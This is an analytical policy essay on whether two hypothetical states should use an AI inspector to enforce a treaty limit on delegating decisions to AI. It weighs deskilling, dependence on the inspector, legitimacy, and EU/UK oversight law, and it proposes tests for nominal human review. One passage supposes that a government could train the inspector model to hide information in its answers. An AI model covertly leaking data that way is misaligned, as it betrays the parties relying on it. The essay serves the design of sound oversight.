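The case for using the inspector begins with the difficulty of sustaining limits on AI, which Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Their proposed remedies include laws that require human oversight of critical decisions and restrict what AI may do on its own. Such limits reduce the value AI could provide, and the more they reduce it, the stronger the incentive to evade them. A country that adopts them alone may also fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve mostly as stopgaps and to depend on international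 coordination.

Coordination depends in turn on what each government believes about the other. Suppose each values the result at 3 if both keep the delegation limit, 2 if it alone breaks the limit, 1 if both break it and 0 if it alone keeps it. Let p be the probability, in Arden's view, that Belmark will keep the limit. Arden can then expect

- 3p if it keeps the limit
- 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p if it breaks the limit

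Keeping the limit is better only if p is more than one half. If Arden puts p at 40% and Belmark thinks the same of Arden, both will let AI decide, though both would prefer that neither did. An inspector that both trust could raise p to 80%, and then both would do better to keep the limit.

This supports a view we might call bounded delegation, in which the two governments delegate one narrow, revocable task to prevent many delegations that nobody checks. The AI inspector might reach a few thousand contested verdicts a year, whereas without enforcement, AI could end up making most of two million ministry decisions. A government that refused the inspector on principle would keep human judgment over the verdicts but might lose it over the detentions, because human inspectors would struggle to cover the ministries.

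Kulveit and colleagues argue that remedies of this kind, which use one institution to contain another, can shift the burden instead of removing it. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them from the proceeds, they come to depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes. Similarly, people's control over detentions would depend on their control over the AI inspector. That is a real danger, but watching one system closely is probably easier than watching thousands of ministries and companies, as long as the delegation remains limited.

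For that, the inspector would have to meet four conditions, including a fixed task and no power to act on its own verdicts. Its task must be to answer a written list of questions and return the unclear ones to people. It must not be able to impose a penalty, for example, or trigger a report to other states. This limit on its power protects less than it seems to if the commission approves nearly every verdict unread.

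The governments must also be able to replace the inspector, because a clause that lets them switch it off is not enough if nothing else can do its work.

Finally, no single party may control the inspector's design. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, illustrates the danger with COMPAS, software that informs American courts' decisions about whether to detain defendants before trial. Previously, an individual could influence such decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. The head of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could do so by telling engineers to use a different understanding of fairness. Building the inspector jointly would prevent Arden or Belmark from gaining that power, but a company that supplied the underlying AI model to both could still gain it.

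### Loss of human skill

A right to take the task back is of little use if nobody can still do it. Some evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to spot these growths. The clinics then used the AI on some days and not on others.

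The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations without AI | Patients | Doctor found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer) |
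|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when the clinics used AI, the rate was 25.3%, which was better than without AI in the same months but no better than the doctors' rate before the clinics introduced AI.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. They examined 795 people before AI was introduced and 1,382 after. The later group included more men, in whom doctors usually find more adenomas, so that difference would not explain a drop. The researchers adjusted for several differences between the two groups, but the adjustments may have missed something. The rate also fell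 most at the two clinics where it had started highest, and unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The researchers did not know how long the doctors had spent looking for adenomas. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because the time could greatly affect how many they found. She also notes that 19 doctors is a small sample and that their detection rate was low by American standards.

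Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill in a prospective trial of 13 doctors in Norway. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, a difference that was not statistically significant. The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI, but their results did not change significantly between the first phase and the last.

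Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss may therefore be temporary. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a third study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their unassisted work. But their team included developers of the AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a signal that needs further testing, which seems right.

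In all three studies, the doctors went on examining patients themselves. Treaty inspectors might stop judging cases altogether, and then their number would shrink even if no individual lost any skill. If an inspectorate of 40 people loses a tenth of its staff each year and recruits nobody, about 14 will be left after ten years. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to invest less in training people for work that they think AI will soon do, so the shortage could begin before the AI inspector is ready. The two governments could prevent the shortage by having a small team judge some cases from scratch every year, though they would be paying for work that the AI inspector did better.

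### Dependence on the inspector

Even with skilled people available, the governments might be unable to tolerate an interruption in inspections. Suppose that in the eighth year the commission discovers that the AI inspector has been misreading one ministry's records, and that repairing it will take six months. If the governments switch it off, neither will know what the other is doing. In the earlier calculation, Arden's estimate that Belmark is keeping the limit could fall from 80% back to 40%, and the agreement could collapse. The governments would then have a good reason to leave a faulty inspector running, and the more they valued the agreement, the stronger that reason would be.

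People may also stop looking for faults. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, call it "embeddedness" when an institution becomes harder to question as it becomes part of daily life. They cite research finding that regular contact with an institution makes people less critical of it and more likely to overlook unethical behaviour. They expect the same to happen with automated decision systems, especially since many people already consider them objective.

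A spare inspector would reduce the dependence. It could be a second AI system that has already passed the same tests, or a human team large enough to sample the ministries for six months. Even a sample that caught only widespread violations might keep the agreement in force. Governments would have to pay for the spare even in years when they did not need it, so this is the condition they are most likely to neglect.

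### Extension to new rules

An inspector that already reads every e-mail, log and set of minutes can answer another question with little extra work. Arden and Belmark might first ask it whether people decide on detentions, then whether they decide on tax penalties, and later which officials keep objecting to government policy. Adding tax penalties sounds reasonable, but asking which officials object would turn an inspector of ministries into a tool for watching their staff, without any new access to the files.

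Stone and Mittelstadt offer a principle against such drift. When someone's power changes or passes to somebody new, this creates a new relationship that needs its own justification. By that principle, people who consent to an inspector of detentions have not yet consented to an inspector of tax penalties.

The inspector's test results also do not apply to new rules. The governments would have to write and plant new breaches to test it on each one, which would at least slow the expansion.

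### Who inspects the inspector?

If people need AI to check the AI inspector, they also need some way to check the second system, and a third system added for that purpose would need checking too. Kulveit and colleagues describe this problem in government generally. People can question human officials and hold them to account, but AI decisions may be too complex for people to review, and any review may rely on more AI.

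The chain can end at a check that people can carry out themselves. Lazar argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority. He is writing about power within a political community, not about treaties, but his standard is useful for deciding where the chain should end. It is demanding but not impossible, since not every citizen would have to understand the weights of an AI model.

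The planted breaches and the short program that confirms citations already come close, since people can count how many breaches the inspector catches and read the program's code themselves. These checks can end the chain of checks for questions of fact and familiar kinds of violation. They cannot show whether the inspector reads the rule as people would in cases nobody has planted.

For that, people have to judge real cases, but they may not need many. A hidden violation can sit in one file among millions, whereas a misreading of the rule will usually affect a large number of files. Suppose the AI inspector's idea of what it means to decide leads to a different verdict from the commission's in 5% of cases. If isolated human auditors judged 200 random cases without seeing its verdicts, and read the rule as the commission does, they could expect about ten disagreements. The chance of finding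 none would be

0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035

or less than one in 25,000. At a working day per case, the auditors would need 1,600 hours, which is less than a year's work for one person.

The public would still have to trust the auditors, because it could not see the files. But it could know who the auditors were and how the two governments had chosen them, and the auditors could explain their reading of the rule without revealing Belmark's secrets. This would only partly meet Lazar's standard. The public would be trusting the auditors much as people already trust human inspectors, and that works only as long as some people can still judge a case without help.

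### A right to judgment by people

The objections so far concern what might happen later, and they would be much weaker if the inspector stayed accurate, bounded and replaceable. Another objection would remain, which is that an inspector can give a correct verdict without having any right to give one.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that discussions of automated decisions often confuse legitimacy, or why someone may hold power over others, with accuracy, expertise or efficiency. Using Lazar's categories, they ask who exercises power, how, and for what purpose. One of their examples is why Magistrate Smith, and not Joe, may decide someone's bail. Even if Joe were better than the magistrate at predicting who will flee, he would have no right to lock anybody up, because no one has given him the authority. Public trust would not give him that authority either, since people can trust someone who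 doesn't deserve it.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) separates the legitimacy of an outcome from the legitimacy of the procedure and structure behind it. An AI hiring system might recommend each group of applicants at the same rate and still be unjust if rejected applicants had no way to correct an error. Nor does a transparent procedure excuse results that stay bad for one group. For Arden and Belmark, the 990 correct verdicts concern the outcome. Procedure concerns whether an accused company can learn the reasons and object, and structure concerns who chose the inspector's definition of deciding. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also treats reasons, participation and review as basic requirements of public automation, alongside accuracy.

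None of this yet shows that a person must do the judging. Stone and Mittelstadt allow that different kinds of power may need different justifications. They find that consent often fails to justify automated systems, because people do not understand or cannot avoid them, but they are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation. If the parliaments of Arden and Belmark openly approved the AI inspector and its definition of deciding, it would have a much better claim to authority than Joe.

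In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make the stronger claim that those who judge should be people who could themselves face judgment, as jurors could. In a passage that the legal review site Jotwell quotes, they write that citizens of a democracy do not stand outside judgment "as if responding, in awe or trepidation, to the proclamations of an oracle". They think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

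In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that people should keep some kinds of judgment even if machines become better in every practical respect. They add that mercy is central to a humane legal system and cannot be automated.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that this exchange of roles matters because of what it achieves, and that AI judges might achieve the same things in other ways. For instance, if the purpose is to make judges careful, a careful machine would be enough. The reply is less convincing if the purpose is for citizens to govern themselves, because judging is then part of what they value.

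Inspection between states already has a version of role reversal. Arden's delegates know that if they read the rule harshly, Belmark's delegates can apply the same reading to Arden next month. An AI inspector has no such reason for restraint. But a state or a company can't be sent to prison like a criminal defendant, and it is hard to see why either should have a right to mercy. The Belmark manager has a stronger claim to mercy, because she could lose her job if an AI inspector concluded that she had not really decided.

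It also has to be weighed against the claims of the people the delegation limit protects. Under the agreement, a suspect in Belmark has a right to have a person decide whether she is detained. If an AI decides instead, the more accurate inspector is more likely to discover it, and some of the 40 extra mistakes human inspectors would make could leave people like her in a cell.

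## What rules would keep the decision with people?

Requiring a person to approve every verdict would not keep the decision with people, because the person can approve without looking. Recent EU and UK laws therefore try to describe what the person must be able to do, or must actually do. The Arden–Belmark commission would fail the stricter of these tests whenever the files stay sealed. The two governments could adopt stronger rules, but each rule would take more time, reduce secrecy or leave them less certain.

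### Human oversight in EU and UK law

The EU's AI Act focuses on equipping people to oversee AI systems effectively. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, developers of high-risk systems (those for sensitive uses such as hiring or policing) must design them so that the people in charge can interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Developers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

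Nearly all of this concerns what reviewers could do if they chose to. The article is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

A two-person check could also help with accusations under the delegation limit. If each reviewer would approve a false accusation 30% of the time, and they judged independently, both would approve it only 9% of the time. But while reviewers can verify a face match by comparing the photographs, a second signature adds no protection when both delegates receive the same one-word verdict and have nothing to compare. The EU also allows exceptions to the check when it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken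 match could easily lead to someone being detained.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's rules on automated decisions, which took full effect on 5 February 2026, permit most such decisions. If one significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it, let them contest it and have a person intervene if they ask.

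The Act does not define "meaningful". Ministers can declare, with Parliament's approval, that a particular kind of involvement counts or does not count as meaningful. If Arden and Belmark copied this clause, whoever held that power would control what the delegation limit meant.

The intelligence services face a weaker test. Their decisions count as automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. The Belmark managers had that opportunity every time, so under this test they decided all 400 releases, though under the ordinary test they probably did not decide most of them. The Act therefore comes close to the transfer view for most organisations and to the instrument view for the intelligence services.

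The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, sets out the ordinary test in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should examine the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence the decision and have the authority to alter it. The reviewer should also understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data behind the decision. With good training, the commission could meet all of these criteria except the last, for which it would also need the files.

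The guidance does not count designing a system as involvement in its decisions, so Arden and Belmark could not claim to have decided every case when they built the inspector. It also does not accept occasional spot-checks, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement.

But the ICO also says that a system does not make a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a person has already set. Its example is a business that chooses which payment cards to accept and lets a computer reject the others. By that reasoning, as in the American rulings on delegation, an AI inspector that only compared signing times with an agreed limit would not be deciding anything.

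The guidance concerns decisions about individuals, and it may still change. In August, Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) expected a final version that summer, followed in 2027 by a code that courts must take into account. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

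The privacy group EPIC warned the ICO about a loophole in which a human presses a button while the system makes all the meaningful decisions. The current draft formally closes this loophole by excluding token involvement, but the ICO has found that people who believe they are reviewing decisions may still have only token involvement.

The evidence comes from recruitment. Most of the employers in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* thought their software only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. But the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applications. In its case study, software rates each applicant red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review everyone, but she studies the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated, although she clicked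 the button each time.

Delegates on a treaty commission would probably show the opposite imbalance, studying the AI's accusations closely but only glancing at its clearances. By the ICO's reasoning, only the findings of violation would then be human decisions, and the AI would be deciding which parties had complied.

### An AI arbitrator with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private settlement of disputes outside the courts, already has AI draft rulings for people to sign. It launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who both agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* and a summary by the law firm Dechert describe the procedure:

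1. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The AI system summarises the case, and both sides correct the summaries.
3. A human arbitrator reads the summary and the parties' comments, then directs the system to analyse the main issues.
4. The arbitrator can edit the list of issues and comment on the analysis. The system then drafts an award, which is the ruling on who owes what.
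5. The arbitrator revises the draft if necessary, signs the award and takes responsibility for it.

The parties see the summaries but not the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or changed nothing. The Association reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. Its page on the system doesn't give a figure for how often arbitrators change a draft, and the savings don't show how much time arbitrators spend on each draft.

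Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators could end up reviewing an algorithm's output, with "post-hoc validation" replacing their own reasoning. Pipkin, in *From Skeptic to Steward*, is more confident. He is a construction lawyer on the Association's panel who helped test the system in 2025, and he writes that the developers' care turned his scepticism into trust. He is also reassured that an experienced arbitrator reviews and signs each award. That safeguard depends on arbitrators continuing to check closely, but people tend to check less closely as they come to trust a system.

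The Association has chosen a favourable setting. It accepts only cases that the parties can argue on documents, which, as Mayer Brown (2025) points out, excludes disputes that depend on a witness's credibility. A dispute over who decided to release a model might depend on whether the manager was telling the truth. In the Association's cases, the arbitrator and both parties can also read the evidence, while Arden and its delegates would receive only a verdict.

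Arden and Belmark could still copy the step in which the parties correct the summaries. The Belmark company could read the AI inspector's summary of its records inside the secure enclave and point out mistakes. But it would have no reason to correct a misreading that made it look innocent, and Arden could not correct it either because it cannot see the summary.

The think tank Forethought has sketched a system with a much smaller role for people. AI adjudicators would gather the evidence, explain their rulings in detail and, where possible, carry out the remedy automatically, for example by releasing money held in escrow. The loser could pay a small fee for an automated review or a larger fee to involve human auditors, and could eventually go to court. Human appeals would rarely be needed, and audits of sampled cases would check the system's rulings. Forethought thinks the full version needs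 more fairness and neutrality than AI can offer today. As a first step, it suggests running such a system alongside ordinary arbitration, which would still decide the cases.

Rare appeals might mean that the rulings were good, but they might also mean that appealing cost too much or that losers could not tell what had gone wrong. For compliance, the larger problem is that nobody would appeal a wrongful clearance, because the company that benefited would keep quiet and Arden wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

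In UK law, according to ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, a person's part in making a decision is "human involvement", and a review afterwards, when someone asks for one, is "human intervention". The Association's arbitrators are supposed to provide human involvement, and Forethought's auditors are supposed to provide human intervention.

The 2025 Act also requires human review in secret cases without anyone having to request it. Police and other law enforcement bodies may skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as national security, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. A treaty could require the same for clearances that nobody is in a position to challenge.

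### Inquiries and silence

Arden and Belmark could agree that an AI inspector's accusation would start a human investigation without proving anything, and that a clearance would not close an inquiry or stop either government from asking for a closer look. Investigating the accusations is feasible, at about 1,700 hours for the 10 million records in the earlier example.

Clearances are harder, because nearly 10 million records can't all remain open to investigation. The governments would need a quota. Suppose each may investigate 20 of the other's 1,000 offices a year, at 100 hours per office, and that AI secretly makes the decisions in ten offices that the AI inspector has cleared. If Arden picks offices at random, its chance of reaching at least one of the ten is

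1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 18%

With 60 inquiries the chance rises to 46%, but the work rises from 2,000 hours to 6,000. Arden would do better with tips from whistleblowers, and a ministry that cheated would never know whether its office was next. People would also decide how much doubt to tolerate when they set the quota, as in the 1963 choice between three inspections and seven. Belmark would want a low quota, since Arden could use inquiries to spy or to harass officials.

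The governments could also agree that silence does not count as approval. In the American telephone case, a rate took effect 14 days after publication unless the regulator acted. Under the opposite rule, a verdict would have no effect until a named delegate had read the case and signed her reasons. If each case took a working day, five people could review 1,000 cases in a year.

This rule also rewards stalling, because Belmark's delegates could block an accusation by never answering it. Even without such a rule, the IAEA's governors took 22 months over Iran. The agreement could prevent this by sending a case to other people if the delegates had not ruled within, for example, 60 days. It should also require the commission to label clearances that no person had reviewed. If the delegates reviewed 300 of the 1,000 cases, the commission would have to report the other 700 as "examined by AI and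 undecided". Belmark's ministries would dislike that label, since they had agreed to inspection partly to prove their good behaviour.

### A human panel or rival inspectors

The delegates need access to the evidence so that they can give their own reasons. If Belmark will not show its files to all of them, the two governments could appoint a small panel, vetted by both, with the power to open sealed evidence. In Rowstron's prototype, only the inspected company can decrypt the AI auditor's full log. Arden, Belmark and a neutral custodian could instead each hold one part of the key, with any two parts enough to open the log. Arden would then need the agreement of Belmark or the custodian to start a review, and Belmark could not block one alone.

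The panel could judge only a small share of the cases. If three members spent a week on each, a case would take 120 hours, and a panel of six could judge about 80 of the 1,000 cases in a year. People would have real authority in those 80. The panel has to stay small because its members would learn secrets that can't be erased from their memories.

Someone must choose the 80 cases. If only accused parties could bring a case to the panel, it would spend the whole year on accusations and never see a wrongful clearance. The governments could reserve half of the places for clearances drawn at random. If 5% of clearances were wrong, the chance of finding at least one in 40 would be

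1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

Another option is for each government to run its own AI inspector on the other's records. Arden's leaders could then question the engineers who built their inspector and have it corrected without Belmark's consent. People could also check the cases where the two inspectors disagreed. If there were 70 of these among the 1,000 cases, the panel could judge all 70, but it would have time for only ten others. The two inspectors might both be wrong in some of the remaining 930, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

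Belmark would take a risk by letting a rival's program read its secret files. It could examine the code but could not rule out that Arden had trained the model to hide information in its answers. Limiting each inspector to one-word answers would keep such leaks small.

A national inspector may also be biased. Arden could set its system to report anything remotely suspicious. If this raised the share of lawful records it wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 1%, people would have about 100,000 lawful records to review instead of 10,000. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year's work for ten people. The agreement could limit how many records each inspector may flag, and could require both systems to pass the same tests on planted violations and on lawful records. The limit would give Arden a reason to keep its inspector accurate, if it wanted to use its flags well.

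### Human judgment first and fixed terms

The commission could have people judge a share of the cases before they see the AI inspector's verdict. Doing this for 50 of the 1,000 cases, at a day each, would take 400 hours and keep some people in practice. It would not give people any more say in the other 950 cases, for the reason the ICO gives about spot-checks, so its main purpose would be to measure the inspector's performance.

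A sample of 50 gives only a rough measurement. Suppose people agreed with the AI inspector in all 50 cases. The true rate of disagreement could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

at 95% confidence, which would mean about 55 disagreements hidden among the other 950.

Disagreements would also be awkward to interpret if the AI inspector was usually right. Suppose it gets 99% of verdicts right and people get 95% right, with independent errors. Of 50 cases, they would disagree in about

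50 × (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 3

and in roughly five out of six such disagreements the people would be wrong. A disagreement should therefore lead to a second look by other people, and not to an automatic reversal. There is a risk that governments would see these results and conclude that the human judges were a waste of money. But some disagreements may be about what the rule means, where neither side is simply wrong, and those are the cases that the commission most needs to hear about.

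Finally, the inspector's authority could lapse unless both governments renewed it. Someone would then have to argue for it again every few years, and a government that had grown uneasy could simply let it expire. The cost is instability. If each government had a 90% chance of voting to renew, and the votes were independent, both would renew 81% of the time. With a vote every two years, the inspector would have to survive five votes to last a decade, and its chance of doing so would be

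0.81⁵ ≈ 35%

With a vote every five years, the chance would be about 66%. A government could also threaten to vote no to win a concession on trade or borders.

The inspector's authority should expire, but the delegation limit should stay in force. ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's advice on auditing AI systems, suggests having a fallback in case reviewers doubt a system's competence, and agreeing in advance how long it will be used. The spare inspector would be Arden and Belmark's fallback, so they would not have to renew a bad inspector for fear of having none.

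### Signs of nominal oversight

Even with all these rules, delegates might sign what the AI inspector gave them. Outsiders could look for evidence of this in records that the commission can publish without revealing anything from the files.

| Sign | What to record | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Hours spent on the evidence, separately for accusations and clearances | A delegate may leave a file open unread, or already know the case well |
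| Reversal rate | Every overruled verdict, with the reasons | Good and bad oversight can produce the same rate |
| Access to evidence | The share of cases in which a reviewer opened the records before ruling | Opening a record is not the same as understanding it |
| Consequences of disagreeing | Later postings and promotions of reviewers who overruled the inspector, compared with those who did not | There may be too few such reviewers to compare |

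Anyone who knows the staffing can check for the first sign without access to individual cases. If ten delegates each have 100 hours a year for this work, they have 1,000 hours in total. If a case takes an eight-hour day to judge, they can judge at most 125 a year. A commission that claimed to have reviewed 1,000 would have spent an average of one hour on each. The ICO accordingly advises organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to keep them independent enough to influence senior decision-makers.

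The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers must be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). This would be hard to guarantee for diplomats. If one of Belmark's delegates upheld an accusation against her own country, her government could recall her and give some other reason.

The same advice treated routine agreement as a warning sign when reviewers could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed the outputs. Agreement alone would not be enough, since reviewers of a very good system should agree with it nearly all the time. In the earlier notation (p for the share of verdicts that are right, r for the share of those left alone, c for the share of wrong ones corrected), the reversal rate is

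p·(1 − r) + (1 − p)·c

Very different values of p, r and c can produce the same rate. Here are three commissions that each reverse about ten of 1,000 verdicts:

| | Wrong before review | Wrong verdicts corrected | Right verdicts spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent inspector, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor inspector, careless reviewers | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
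| Excellent inspector, reviewers who reverse at random | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

All three would publish a reversal rate of 1%. A higher rate would not prove much either, because delegates who knew outsiders were watching the rate could overturn a few minor verdicts each month.

Someone has to measure c directly to tell the commissions apart. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. Arden and Belmark could have an independent team insert 40 wrong verdicts among the real ones, withdraw them before they took effect and count how many the reviewers caught. The first commission would catch all 40, the second about two and the third probably none. The test works only where reviewers can open the evidence. Delegates who saw only the verdict would do no better than the third commission, however conscientious they were.
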